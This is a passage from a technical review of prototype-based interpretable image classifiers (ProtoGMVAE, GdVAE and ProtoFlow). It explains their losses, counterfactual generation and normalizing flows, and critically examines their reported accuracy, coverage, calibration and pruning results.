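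$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{m} q_j\Big[\|x - g(z_j)\|^2 + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_j, \sigma_j^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\hat\mu_j, \hat\sigma_j^2)\big) + \log(m\,q_j)\Big] + L_{\text{pred}}$$

where $z_j$ is a draw from $\mathcal{N}(\mu_j, \sigma_j^2)$ and $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the cross-entropy of the classifier. The first two terms in the brackets measure how badly component $j$ accounts for the image. The third, added up over the components, is the KL divergence between the probabilities and an even spread. It is zero if all components are equally likely and $\log m$ if one has all the probability, which is 3.9 for 50 components.

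The second term encourages the components to spread out. Suppose the codes have one dimension and unit variance, and half the images have codes around −3 and half around 3. With a single component at 0, the divergence is 4.5 for each image, but it falls to zero if one component moves to −3 and another to 3. The encoder could also avoid the penalty by moving all the codes to 0, but then the decoder couldn't distinguish the two kinds of image. But the loss doesn't require the model to use every component. When each image is assigned entirely to one component, the third term is $\log m$ whichever components are used.

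Training has two stages. First, every part except the classification layer learns without labels, so the components start out as clusters of images. Then the whole network trains together.

The classifier is a linear layer without a constant term, and its only inputs are the component probabilities:

$$v_k = \sum_{j} W_{kj}\,q_j.$$

Blanchard and colleagues kept the code $z$ out of classification because two similar images can belong to different classes. Training for reconstruction pulls the codes of such images together, while training for classification pushes them apart.

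If two components have weights of 6 and 2 for "shirt" and 1 and 5 for "coat", an image that belongs to them with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets $3.6 + 0.8 = 4.4$ points for "shirt" and $0.6 + 2.0 = 2.6$ for "coat", so the model predicts "shirt". If the image belonged entirely to the first component, its scores would be that component's weights, 6 and 1. A component's assigned class is therefore the class the model predicts for any image that belongs entirely to it, which makes the weight table much easier to read than in the earlier models. In the networks of Li and colleagues and of García-Cuesta and colleagues, an image could lie exactly on a prototype and still get its class from its distances to all the others.

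The model shows component $j$ by decoding the mean of its Gaussian, $g(\hat\mu_j)$. Components are not assigned to classes in advance, so a varied class can have more of them than a simple one. With 100 components on Fashion-MNIST, only six represented trousers. The sandal prototypes range from flip-flops to heels, whereas ProtoVAE's look like an average of both.

### Coverage measured in pixels

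The three models have different latent spaces, so Blanchard and colleagues compared them using decoded prototypes. For each image, they decoded the closest prototype by the model's own measure and computed the mean squared difference between the decoded picture and the image. For ProtoGMVAE, the closest prototype is the component with the highest probability, and for the other two it is the nearest prototype in latent space. A low average means that most images have a prototype that looks like them.

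| Dataset | ProtoGMVAE | ProtoVAE | PanVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0041 | 0.0086 | 0.0067 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0023 | 0.0076 | 0.0071 |
| SVHN | 0.0027 | 0.0031 | 0.0033 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0031 | 0.0042 | 0.0044 |

ProtoGMVAE has the lowest distance everywhere, by a wide margin on the two greyscale datasets and a narrow one on the house numbers.

The absolute values seem too low. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a mean squared error of 0.0041 over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image adds up to 3.2. The autoencoder of Li and colleagues encoded each image in 40 numbers and still reached only 4.22. Fifty fixed pictures are unlikely to do better, so the table probably uses a different scale, which the paper doesn't specify. The ranking still holds if the scale is the same for all three models.

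The second measure is the variance between the pictures of prototypes of the same class:

| Dataset | ProtoGMVAE | ProtoVAE | PanVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0751 | 0.0525 | 0.0574 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.0791 | 0.0448 | 0.0659 |
| SVHN | 0.0057 | 0.0006 | 0.0022 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0110 | 0.0069 | 0.0076 |

High variance can come from noise as well as from varied examples. PanVAE's original variance on SVHN was 0.0265, more than four times ProtoGMVAE's, because some of its prototypes decoded to noise. Blanchard and colleagues removed those prototypes and recalculated the figure. High variance is therefore evidence of coverage only when the distance to real images is also low, as it is for ProtoGMVAE.

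They note that PanVAE's public code doesn't prune prototypes by default. The *Pantypes* paper doesn't specify when to prune, so the comparison may include prototypes that PanVAE's designers would have deleted. In a supplement, Blanchard and colleagues retested PanVAE with one of its code's pruning options, which removes a prototype after two consecutive epochs (passes through the training data) in which it was closest to no image. They found no significant difference, and ProtoGMVAE stayed ahead on both measures. But PanVAE's distance on Fashion-MNIST rose to 0.0091, which is worse than ProtoVAE's, and its variance on CIFAR-10 fell below ProtoVAE's. So the evidence that PanVAE covers the data better than ProtoVAE is weaker than the evidence that ProtoGMVAE does.

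### Odd or even digits

In another test, Blanchard and colleagues trained ProtoVAE and ProtoGMVAE to separate odd from even digits in MNIST. Each class contained five different shapes, and the researchers randomly made some digits rarer than others. With 20 prototypes, a model with good coverage should show every digit at least once.

Most of ProtoVAE's prototypes decoded to abstract shapes, and almost all the test images were closest to just a few of them. ProtoGMVAE spread the images much more evenly across its prototypes. In a map of ProtoVAE's latent space, the prototypes were at the far ends of the clusters. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that this position helps classification because it puts each prototype as far as possible from the wrong class.

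They count the abstract shapes against ProtoVAE. The shapes are useless as a summary of the data, but they may accurately show where the prototypes lie. If a prototype is far from every training code, a clean picture of a 7 would mislead viewers into thinking it sits among the sevens, whereas a meaningless shape lets them see that it resembles no digit. In this respect the shape is more faithful than the clear 0 that García-Cuesta and colleagues found, which looked like evidence for the wrong class.

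This defence is only partly convincing. The decoder wasn't trained in such regions, so the particular shape may be arbitrary, and it doesn't show which class the prototype supports. A low round-trip error would at least show that the encoder maps the shape back close to the prototype, but the paper doesn't report one.

The count of closest images also doesn't show that the other prototypes are unused. Suppose an image has squared distances of 9 and 16 to two remote prototypes, the first with a weight of 40 for "odd" and the second with a weight of 40 for "even". The similarities are about 0.105 and 0.061, so together the two prototypes put "odd" ahead by 1.8 points, even if a third prototype is closer to the image than both. Deleting the prototypes one at a time and counting the changed predictions would measure their use directly. If the remote prototypes do affect predictions, replacing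 them with clear digits would make ProtoVAE's explanations more plausible but less faithful.

### What connects the picture to the decision

Blanchard and colleagues want prototypes that "faithfully represent the data distribution", and their measurements support the claim that ProtoGMVAE's prototypes do. Faithfulness to the classifier is a separate requirement that the pixel distance doesn't measure. Shuffling the class weights would ruin the predictions but leave that distance unchanged.

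ProtoVAE computes similarities from the positions of its prototypes, so those positions affect every prediction. In ProtoGMVAE, a small network calculates the probabilities $q_j$ directly from the image's features. Deleting the component means, the code branch and the decoder after training would not change any prediction. When the model gives component 12 a probability of 70 per cent, it hasn't compared the image with picture 12 or with the code behind it, and the probability is connected to them only through training.

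That connection is real, as the loss shows. Write $c_j$ for the reconstruction error plus the divergence under component $j$. Without the classification loss, the probabilities that minimise the total are

$$q_j = \frac{e^{-c_j}}{\sum_l e^{-c_l}},$$

so a component gets a high probability when it accounts well for the image. The images it claims then have codes near $\hat\mu_j$, and the decoded mean should resemble them.

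The classification loss can pull the probabilities away from these values. For example, a handwritten 4 might look more like a 9, with $c = 5$ for a component of fours and $c = 3$ for a component of nines. The formula then gives the component of fours 12 per cent. Suppose each component has a weight of 10 for its own class and 0 for the other. If the encoder can choose the probabilities freely for this training image, the total loss is lowest when the component of fours gets about 60 per cent. The model would then display a clear 4 as its main reason, although the image fits the 9 better, judging by $c$.

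The pixel distances give some evidence about how often this happens. They are measured using the picture chosen by the same probabilities that the classifier uses, so a low average distance means that the chosen picture usually resembles the image. But an average over all the images gives little evidence about ambiguous ones, where the labels influence the choice most and a user most needs the explanation.

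Another result suggests that the labels do matter. On Fashion-MNIST, Blanchard and colleagues got 91.5 per cent accuracy with both 20 and 150 components. If components grouped clothes by appearance alone, 20 of them would probably mix some shirts with coats, and more components would help separate them. Either the labels change the assignments, or the classifier relies on small differences among the 20 probabilities that someone looking at the top few pictures wouldn't notice.

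A direct test would be to encode each rendered prototype and check that its own component gets nearly all the probability and that the model predicts its assigned class. The paper doesn't include this test, though it would need only one pass through the network per prototype.

Using the mean as the picture may also cause trouble. In *Deep Image Prototype Learning with Geometric Heat-Kernel Priors*, Xing, Zeevi and colleagues (2026) object that the mean of a latent cluster can fall where no image has its code, and that such means decode to blurred pictures. Their model groups medical images without labels and instead uses a medoid, the code in the cluster with the highest total closeness to the others. For codes at 0, 1 and 5, the mean is 2, which belongs to no image, while the medoid is 1. On brain scans, their cluster centres were sharper than those of two models that use means. They didn't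 test ProtoGMVAE, where the problem may be small, since its pictures on Fashion-MNIST are mostly clear.

### The cost in accuracy

ProtoGMVAE is the least accurate of the three models on every dataset in the comparison. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

| Dataset | ProtoGMVAE | ProtoVAE | PanVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
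| SVHN | 90.0 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |

The differences on the first two datasets are small. On CIFAR-10, ProtoGMVAE misclassifies 260 more of the 10,000 test images than ProtoVAE does, and on SVHN it makes over 25% more errors.

Blanchard and colleagues attribute the gap to organising the latent space by appearance. The mixture keeps images that look alike close together, which makes it harder to separate classes that look alike. ProtoVAE and PanVAE can move such classes further apart, but a prototype's position is then less closely related to how its image looks. Blanchard and colleagues consider the gap acceptable for the gain in interpretability.

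The explanation is plausible, but ProtoGMVAE also differs from ProtoVAE in its two-stage training and its classifier's input, and either could lower accuracy. The explanation also fits poorly with the reason for classifying from $y$, which was to keep classification from conflicting with reconstruction. Training the same model with several weights on the classification loss would show whether accuracy rises as the pixel distance gets worse. Blanchard and colleagues report only one setting, with the two losses weighted equally, and leave the accuracy gap to future work.

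## GdVAE: class prototypes with counterfactual images

Encoding a decoded image again shows how the classifier responds to it, a test that Blanchard and colleagues didn't report for ProtoGMVAE. Haselhoff, Trelenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Gaussian Discriminant Variational Autoencoder (GdVAE)*, ran such a test on counterfactual images and built it into training. A counterfactual image is an input changed so that the model classifies it differently, such as a serious face altered until the model labels it "smiling".

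The smallest pixel change that flips a decision is rarely a good explanation. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that such changes tend to exploit weaknesses of the network without altering anything a person would recognise. Haselhoff and colleagues therefore change the image's latent code and decode the result.

### Class means as prototypes

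GdVAE is a conditional VAE, so its encoder and decoder both receive a class label along with their usual input. Each class $i$ has its own Gaussian prior, and a small network computes the prior's mean $\mu_i$ from the label. As in ProtoVAE, the KL term pulls the codes of the class's images towards $\mu_i$.

The same Gaussians do the classifying. Gaussian discriminant analysis uses Bayes' theorem to work out which class most probably produced a code $z$. If $\pi_i$ is the frequency of class $i$ and all classes share the variances $\sigma_j^2$, the score of class $i$ is, up to a constant,

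$$\log \pi_i - \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{(z_j - \mu_{ij})^2}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

The prototypes are the class means, and the classifier's only trainable parameters are those of the Gaussians. Closeness to a prototype always raises the score of that prototype's class, unlike in the network of García-Cuesta and colleagues.

A prototype's picture is less certain evidence, because the decoder also receives the label as an extra number. As in the model of Singh and colleagues, the label alone could make the decoder draw a 0. Decoding a GdVAE prototype with the wrong label would show how much of the picture comes from the code.

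The encoder also needs a label, but a new image has none. GdVAE therefore estimates the label's probabilities, starting from the class frequencies, and updates the estimate three times. Each time, it draws 20 codes from the encoder, using each label in proportion to the current estimate, then classifies the codes and averages the resulting probabilities to get the next estimate.

With one prototype per class, GdVAE correctly classified 99.0 per cent of test images on MNIST, 65.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 96.7 per cent on CelebA, where the task was to classify faces by gender. A black-box network with the same architecture scored 99.3, 69.0 and 96.7. ProtoVAE, reduced to one prototype per class, scored higher on CIFAR-10 (76.6 per cent) because of its data augmentation and preprocessing. With the same preparation, GdVAE scored 76.8. Haselhoff and colleagues expect that several prototypes per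 class would improve accuracy and give finer control over the changes. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2025) later combined counterfactuals with a mixture of Gaussians.

### The smallest move in latent space

Take two classes, $c$ and $k$, with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which equals the difference between their scores. The terms in $z_j^2$ are the same for both classes and cancel, so the log-odds are linear:

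$$\log\frac{p(c \mid z)}{p(k \mid z)} = w\cdot z + b, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c - \mu_k),$$

where $b$ collects everything that doesn't depend on $z$.

Suppose a user asks for log-odds of $t$. A move $d$ changes the log-odds by $w\cdot d$, so the move must satisfy $w\cdot d = t - w\cdot z - b$. For a given length of $d$, the product $w\cdot d$ changes most when $d$ is parallel to $w$. The shortest move is therefore

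$$d = (t - w\cdot z - b)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}.$$

With $w = (2, 1)$, going from log-odds of 3 to −3 requires a change of −6. Since $\|w\|^2 = 5$, the move is $-\tfrac{6}{5}(2,1) = (-2.4, -1.2)$. It lowers the probability of class $c$ from 95 to 5 per cent.

Haselhoff and colleagues use this Euclidean solution and two others. The second measures distance relative to the variances (the Mahalanobis distance), because theoretical work on VAEs suggests that codes close by this measure decode to images with similar pixels. It replaces the direction $w$ with $\Sigma w$, which is just $\mu_c - \mu_k$, so the code moves parallel to the line between the prototypes:

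$$d = (t - w\cdot z - b)\,\frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

The third solution, which they call global, moves the code straight towards the prototype of the other class until it reaches the requested log-odds.

For a numerical comparison, let the prototypes be $\mu_c = (1, 2)$ and $\mu_k = (-1, -2)$, with variances of 1 and 4 and equally frequent classes. Then $w$ is again $(2, 1)$ and $b$ is zero. A code at $(2, -1)$ has log-odds of 3, and each method brings it to −3:

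| Method | Move | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (−2.40, −1.20) | (−0.40, −2.20) |
| Mahalanobis | (−1.50, −3.00) | (0.50, −4.00) |
| Global | (−2.57, −0.86) | (−0.57, −1.86) |

On real faces, Haselhoff and colleagues could not tell the Euclidean and Mahalanobis pictures apart by eye.

### Encoding the picture again

The moved code has the requested log-odds by construction, but the decoder may not render the code's content faithfully. The consistency check therefore decodes the moved code, encodes the resulting image as if it were new, and compares the classifier's probability with the requested one. For example, if an image generated for log-odds of −3 has log-odds of −1 after re-encoding, the classifier gives class $c$ a probability of 27 per cent instead of 5.

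A regularizer trains the model to do well on this check. For an image $x$ and a requested value $t$, let $x_t$ be the counterfactual picture. The penalty is

$$L_{\text{con}} = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x_t)\,\|\,q_t(z \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $q(z \mid x_t)$ is the Gaussian that the encoder returns for the picture, and $q_t(z \mid x)$ is the encoder's Gaussian for the original image with the mean shifted by $d$. The penalty is low if the encoder maps the picture back to roughly the code that produced it, so it limits the round-trip error along the path between the classes. During training, the requested log-odds are random values between −2.94 and 2.94, which correspond to probabilities between 5 and 95 per cent.

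Without the penalty, the requested and actual probabilities on MNIST already had a correlation of about 0.9. The correlation would be 0.87 even if the classifier's output jumped from 0 to 1 when the requested probability passed 0.5. The images changed the class reliably, but Haselhoff and colleagues found that most of the actual probabilities were close to 0 or 1 instead of the requested values.

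A stronger penalty brought the probabilities closer to the requested values but made the pictures less realistic. At weights above 1, ordinary reconstructions of test images also got worse. The final models use a weight of 1.

### Consistency and realism scores

Haselhoff and colleagues evaluated the counterfactuals on telling 0 from 1 in MNIST and smiling from unsmiling faces in CelebA, at 64 by 64 pixels. For each test image, they requested counterfactuals at 19 probabilities, from 5 to 95 per cent.

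The GdVAE paper adapts five earlier methods for comparison. GANalyze and UDID learn directions in a latent space. ECINN estimates the class means from the data after training, and C3LT trains a neural network to move points in the latent space. These four use GdVAE's encoder and decoder. EBPE trains a new encoder and decoder to produce images to which the classifier assigns the requested probability.

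The table gives the typical error in percentage points, calculated as the square root of the published mean squared error. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures realism by comparing the features of generated and real images, and a lower FID means the features are more alike.

| Method | MNIST error | MNIST FID | CelebA error | CelebA FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GdVAE, Euclidean | 9.7 | 91 | 19.1 | 86 |
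| GdVAE, Mahalanobis | 9.3 | 90 | 18.7 | 86 |
| GdVAE, global | 7.4 | 125 | 14.4 | 129 |
| EBPE | 7.1 | 109 | 11.0 | 192 |
| ECINN | 13.3 | 87 | 23.8 | 95 |
| C3LT | 25.1 | 57 | 19.8 | 101 |
| GANalyze | 26.0 | 55 | 23.3 | 147 |
| UDID | 29.7 | 39 | 20.5 | 178 |

For comparison, a classifier that always answered 50 per cent would have an error of 27.4 points. GdVAE does far better than that on digits but only moderately better on faces, where an error of 19 points means that a request for 75 per cent could easily produce 56 or 94.

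UDID has the most realistic digits and the worst consistency, and the two results are connected. A picture that the classifier scores at 50 per cent should look halfway between a 0 and a 1, but MNIST contains hardly any such digits, so pictures like this make the FID worse (higher). UDID's pictures had an FID of 42 when the classifier was nearly certain of the class and 104 when it wasn't. A method can therefore get a good FID on this task by producing clear 0s and 1s even when an intermediate probability is requested.

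The comparison puts some of the competing methods at a disadvantage. C3LT was designed only to change the class, and its original version did so every time. EBPE was trained for 24 epochs here, compared with 300 in its original study. When Haselhoff and colleagues applied EBPE to a separate classifier and extended training from 24 to 96 epochs, its FID on faces fell from 185 to 120.

### What the check adds to a decoded prototype

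Decoded prototypes can easily be misread, as the face prototypes show. The smiling and unsmiling prototypes both look like women. Haselhoff and colleagues conclude that female prototypes influence the decision about smiling, and they see a possible gender bias. But $w$ depends only on the difference between the prototypes, so a feature that both share equally cancels out of the log-odds. The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of bias. The classifier was right for 91.1 per cent of women and 89.9 per cent of men, a gap smaller than the standard deviation of the men's figure over four training runs (1.4 points). The prototypes may look female only because of an imbalance in the photographs, a possibility the researchers also mention.

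The consistency check measures the classifier's response to a picture, which the prototype pictures alone can't show. When the response follows the request from 5 to 95 per cent, the picture must contain something that the classifier uses. The check also uses the classifier's own encoder. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that C3LT may introduce bias through an external encoder that doesn't match the classifier.

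The check doesn't identify which of the visible changes caused the response. If a counterfactual adds a smile and also lightens the hair, it passes even if the classifier responds only to the smile. GdVAE's global method makes such irrelevant changes by design. If the code in the example above had a third number, for hair colour, with zero weight in $w$, the Euclidean and Mahalanobis moves would leave it unchanged. The global move would shift it six sevenths of the way to the prototype's value without affecting the log-odds. In the experiments, the global method had the best consistency of the three, but the squared pixel error between its faces and the originals was about six times that of the Mahalanobis method.

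Even the smallest latent move can change irrelevant features. If smiles and make-up often occur together in the training photographs, one direction in latent space may control both. Reconstruction also changes the image. The Mahalanobis faces had a mean squared difference of 0.0092 from the original photographs, while GdVAE's reconstructions of CelebA faces, from the model trained on gender, had 0.0091. Most of the difference between a photograph and its counterfactual is therefore probably unrelated to smiling, so it is better to compare the counterfactual with the reconstruction than with the photograph.

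Later researchers have tried to measure or limit such side effects. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) counts how many attributes change besides the intended one. Zeng, Guo and Kristoffersen (2026), in *CLEAR*, restrict the changes to selected regions. For GdVAE, a more direct test would be to undo one visible change at a time, such as restoring the hair, and encode the picture again. If the probability stayed the same, that change didn't matter to the decision.

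A counterfactual can also change the classifier's prediction without looking like the new class. For tasks with more than two classes, Haselhoff and colleagues swapped the scores of the predicted class and the desired one. On CIFAR-10 this changed the prediction for 89 per cent of images with the local method and 97 per cent with the global one, but the images changed mainly in colour and only slightly in shape.

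The encoder may even respond to something that people can't see. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) describes a network that learned to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. Details that weren't visible in the map reappeared in the reconstructed photograph, because the network had hidden them in the map as a faint high-frequency pattern. GdVAE's consistency penalty similarly rewards consistency between the encoder and decoder, whether or not a person can see the features that make them consistent. The published scores can't rule out such a hidden signal.

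A second classifier can help detect a signal in the image that affects only the original encoder. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports the share of successful counterfactuals that also change the prediction of a retrained classifier. Such a signal should leave that prediction unchanged. But an unchanged prediction wouldn't prove that the image is unfaithful, because the original classifier may rely on a feature that the second one ignores.

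## ProtoFlow: prototypes as distributions with an exact inverse

GdVAE needs its consistency penalty because its encoder and decoder are separate networks, and neither exactly undoes the other. ProtoFlow (Carmichael et al., ECCV 2024) avoids this problem by using a normalizing flow, which has an exact inverse. ProtoFlow's prototypes are Gaussian distributions instead of points.

### Densities under a change of variables

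A normalizing flow learns how probable different images are. It maps an image $x$ to a code $z = f(x)$, assumes that the codes follow a simple distribution $p_Z$, and works out the density of the image with the change-of-variables formula:

$$p_X(x) = p_Z(f(x))\,\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

In one dimension, the determinant is the derivative of $f$. Suppose an image is a single number $x$, the flow is $z = 2x$, and the codes follow a standard Gaussian. The image $x = 0.5$ has the code 1, where the Gaussian's density is 0.242. An interval of width 0.01 around $x = 0.5$ becomes an interval of width 0.02 around $z = 1$, so its probability is about $0.242 \times 0.02 = 0.00484$. Dividing this probability by the original width, 0.01, gives a density of 0.484, which is the Gaussian's density times the derivative, 2. Training adjusts $f$ so that the training images get a high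 density.

For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, $\partial f/\partial x$ is a matrix with 3,072 rows and columns, and its determinant would take far too long to compute at every training step. Flows therefore use layers with easy determinants. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves and changes only the second:

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = s(x_1)\odot x_2 + t(x_1).$$

The scale $s$ and the shift $t$ come from an ordinary neural network that reads $x_1$. If the input is $(2, 3)$ and the network returns $s = 0.5$ and $t = 1$ for the first number, the output is $(2, 2.5)$. To recover the input, one runs the same network on the unchanged 2 and computes $(2.5 - 1)/0.5 = 3$. This doesn't require inverting the network, so the network can be arbitrarily complex. The determinant is the product of the scales. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019), a standard review,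 explains that the design that makes a coupling layer efficient also limits its expressive power, which is why flows stack many of them.

An invertible network of this kind can't compress an image into fewer numbers. Li and colleagues' digit model reduced each image to 40 numbers, but an ordinary flow encodes a CIFAR-10 photograph as 3,072, as many as the photograph has colour values. This code keeps the background and camera noise along with the object.

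### Flow classifiers before ProtoFlow

A flow becomes a classifier if each class has its own distribution of codes, because Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each class. Carmichael and colleagues trace this idea to Fetaya and colleagues, who combined the flow Glow with a Gaussian mixture. FlowGMM (2020) did the same with a different flow and learned from partly labelled data. IB-INN (2020) added a setting that trades the quality of the density model for classification accuracy.

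Carmichael and colleagues decided against basing their model on IB-INN because they couldn't reproduce its results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At one setting, the published accuracy was 74.59 per cent and they got 0.12 per cent. They came close to the published figure only at the setting that doesn't model the images at all.

ProtoFlow's nearest predecessor is ProtINN, which Peters (2022) presented in *Extending explainability of generative classifiers with prototypical parts*. ProtINN cuts an image into segments, passes them through a pre-trained invertible network and clusters the results to obtain prototypes. A linear layer turns the similarities between segments and prototypes into class scores. Peters tested it on ImageNet and reported some loss of accuracy.

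However, the prototypes looked like noise, and Carmichael and colleagues report that Peters showed the prototypes' nearest neighbours instead. An exact inverse guarantees that the picture corresponds to the prototype's code, but not that any real image has a similar code.

### A Gaussian mixture for each class

ProtoFlow takes its flow from DenseFlow, which Grcić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2021), in *Densely connected normalizing flows*, designed to estimate the density of images without labels. Carmichael and colleagues replaced its single distribution of codes with one mixture per class, usually of ten Gaussians. Each Gaussian is a prototype. It has a mean $\mu_{ck}$, a separate variance for every latent dimension (collected in $\Sigma_{ck}$) and a mixture weight $\pi_{ck}$, and the weights within a class sum to one:

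$$p(z \mid c) = \sum_{k} \pi_{ck}\,\mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_{ck}, \Sigma_{ck}), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \frac{p(f(x) \mid c)}{\sum_{c'} p(f(x) \mid c')}.$$

The determinant is the same for every class and cancels, so the prediction depends only on where the code lies among the Gaussians. Suppose the code is a single number and the Gaussians have unit variance and equal weights. "Bird" has prototypes at 0 and 6, and "car" has prototypes at 3 and 9. A code at 1 has a density of 0.121 under "bird" and 0.027 under "car", so the probability of "bird" is 82 per cent. Almost all of each density comes from the class's nearest prototype, which is at 0 for "bird" and 3 for "car".

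As in GdVAE, every prototype belongs to a class from the start, and a higher density under a prototype always counts for that class.

Besides the usual classification loss, training uses two further terms. The consistency loss takes two randomly altered copies of an image, $\dot x$ and $\ddot x$, which might differ by a small rotation or a mirror flip. The model predicts a class $\ddot y$ for the second copy, and the loss is $-\log p_X(\dot x \mid \ddot y)$, so training raises the density of the first copy under that class. This term is meant to make the model insensitive to such changes, but it also trains the flow to model images. According to the supplement, the main results also use a direct loss on the density of each image under its correct class, which is missing from the paper's formula.

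The diversity loss is lower when the prototypes of a class are farther apart. It is based on the squared Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For two Gaussians with unit variances, it equals $1 - \exp(-\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2/8)$. If the means differ by 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions, the exponent is −384 and the distance is effectively 1, so moving the prototypes slightly no longer changes the loss. Carmichael and colleagues divide the exponent by the number of dimensions, which lowers the distance to 0.12 and lets training continue.

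The rescaled term therefore keeps pushing two prototypes apart long after they stop overlapping. Like the volume term in PanVAE, it does not depend on whether any images lie where the prototypes end up.

### Accuracy, density and misplaced certainty

The table gives the main results. Bits per dimension measures the density model by the average number of bits it would need to store one colour value. The calibration error is the average gap, in percentage points, between the probability the model gives for its prediction and the share of such predictions that are correct.

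| Dataset | Accuracy (per cent) | Bits per dimension | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.36 | 0.535 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.54 | 3.95 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.80 | 5.03 | 29.2 |
| Flowers-102 | 59.80 | 13.5 | 14.1 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 53.58 | 4.89 | 45.9 |

Carmichael and colleagues claim state-of-the-art accuracy among flow classifiers on all tasks. The claim holds for CIFAR-100 and for CIFAR-10, where IB-INN reached 91.28 per cent at best and FlowGMM 88.44 per cent. On MNIST, however, FlowGMM was more accurate, at 99.63 per cent.

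ProtoFlow also beats the earlier prototype models on CIFAR-10, including ProtoVAE at 84.6 per cent, but with considerable help. Its flow was pretrained on ImageNet photographs without their labels, and at test time the model averaged its scores over five altered copies of each image and its results over 100 random draws. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the lead comes from the prototypes.

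The only pre-trained versions of DenseFlow work on images of at most 64 by 64 pixels. On the bird photographs that ProtoPNet was designed for, ProtoFlow scored 50.58 per cent, against 76.42 per cent for a ProtoPNet that used 224 by 224 images. Newer flows may remove this limit. *The Coupling Within* (2026) notes that flows scaled badly to large, complex datasets until TarFlow, a 2025 transformer-based flow, became competitive at modelling images.

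ProtoFlow models density much better on CIFAR-10 than on the flower photographs. DenseFlow alone uses 2.98 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, and turning it into a classifier added about one bit per colour value, or 3,000 bits per image. On the flowers, ProtoFlow uses 13.5 bits per dimension. Storing a colour value uncompressed takes only 8 bits, so ProtoFlow does worse here than a model that treats every possible grid of pixels as equally likely.

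ProtoFlow's calibration error is almost as large as its error rate on every dataset except the flowers. On the pets, the model is wrong 46.4 per cent of the time and its calibration error is 45.9 points. The two figures are 30.2 and 29.2 on CIFAR-100, 8.5 and 8.3 on CIFAR-10, and both 0.6 on MNIST. The simplest explanation is that the model gives nearly every prediction a probability close to 100 per cent, whether it is right or wrong. These results don't seem to support Carmichael and colleagues' description of the calibration errors as relatively low, or their claim that the model provides "precise uncertainty quantification".

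Such certainty is expected in a space with thousands of dimensions. If each of 3,072 numbers in a code shifts the log-odds by just 0.01 towards "cat", the shifts add up to about 31, which means odds of about 20 trillion to one. A user can't tell from a prediction of 100 per cent for "cat" whether the image was ambiguous.

### About one working prototype per class

To measure robustness, Carmichael and colleagues added random noise to the images and counted how often the most likely prototype stayed the same. It stayed the same for 99.5 per cent of images on MNIST, 95.0 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 87.9 per cent on CIFAR-10.

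Their diversity score measures how evenly the images spread over the prototypes. If $u_j$ is the share of images whose most likely prototype is $j$, and there are $m$ prototypes in all, the score is

$$S = \frac{-\sum_j u_j \log u_j}{\log m}.$$

The score is 1 when images are divided equally among the prototypes and 0 when they are all assigned to one. It was 0.606 on MNIST, 0.503 on CIFAR-10 and 0.666 on CIFAR-100. Carmichael and colleagues call these scores far from ideal and conclude that many prototypes are redundant.

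With ten prototypes per class, CIFAR-10 has 100 prototypes and CIFAR-100 has 1,000. If each class used only one of its ten, and all classes were equally common, the scores would be $\log 10/\log 100 = 0.500$ and $\log 100/\log 1000 = 0.667$, almost exactly the published values. Other patterns of use could give the same scores, but the pruning results also support this one.

Carmichael and colleagues prune by deleting every prototype whose mixture weight falls below an automatically chosen threshold:

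| Dataset | Prototypes removed (per cent) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 54.0 | 99.39 | 96.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.0 | 91.54 | 91.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 89.9 | 69.80 | 69.63 |

On CIFAR-100 this leaves about 101 prototypes for 100 classes, and the density model gets no worse. This helps users, who have far fewer prototypes to look at, but it also means that the mixtures add little. ProtoFlow was given several prototypes per class so that it could represent different kinds of bird or car separately, yet on CIFAR-100 it does about as well with one Gaussian per class.

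On MNIST, pruning made errors six times as frequent. A prototype with a low mixture weight isn't necessarily useless. It can still determine the class of every image near it, because the weight has little effect on its log-density. Lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.005 subtracts 4.6 from the log-density, while differences in distance can easily change it by hundreds in a space with thousands of dimensions.

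### Good means with noisy samples, and the reverse

To see what the consistency loss does, Carmichael and colleagues trained ProtoFlow on CIFAR-10 with and without it, keeping all other settings the same. For several aeroplane, frog and horse prototypes, they then rendered the mean of each prototype's Gaussian and random samples from it.

With the consistency loss, the means looked fairly good. A viewer could make out a shape, though not a particular object, and Carmichael and colleagues describe two of the means as "bird/car-adjacent". Samples from the same Gaussians, however, were noise. Without the loss, the means were blurred and uninformative, but the samples were clear pictures that matched their class and varied sensibly from class to class.

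Carmichael and colleagues take this as an argument against prototypes that are single points, because someone who saw only the means would prefer the first model and not learn that the region around each mean decodes to noise. They add that the noisy samples suggest these regions aren't informative about the model, at least to a human.

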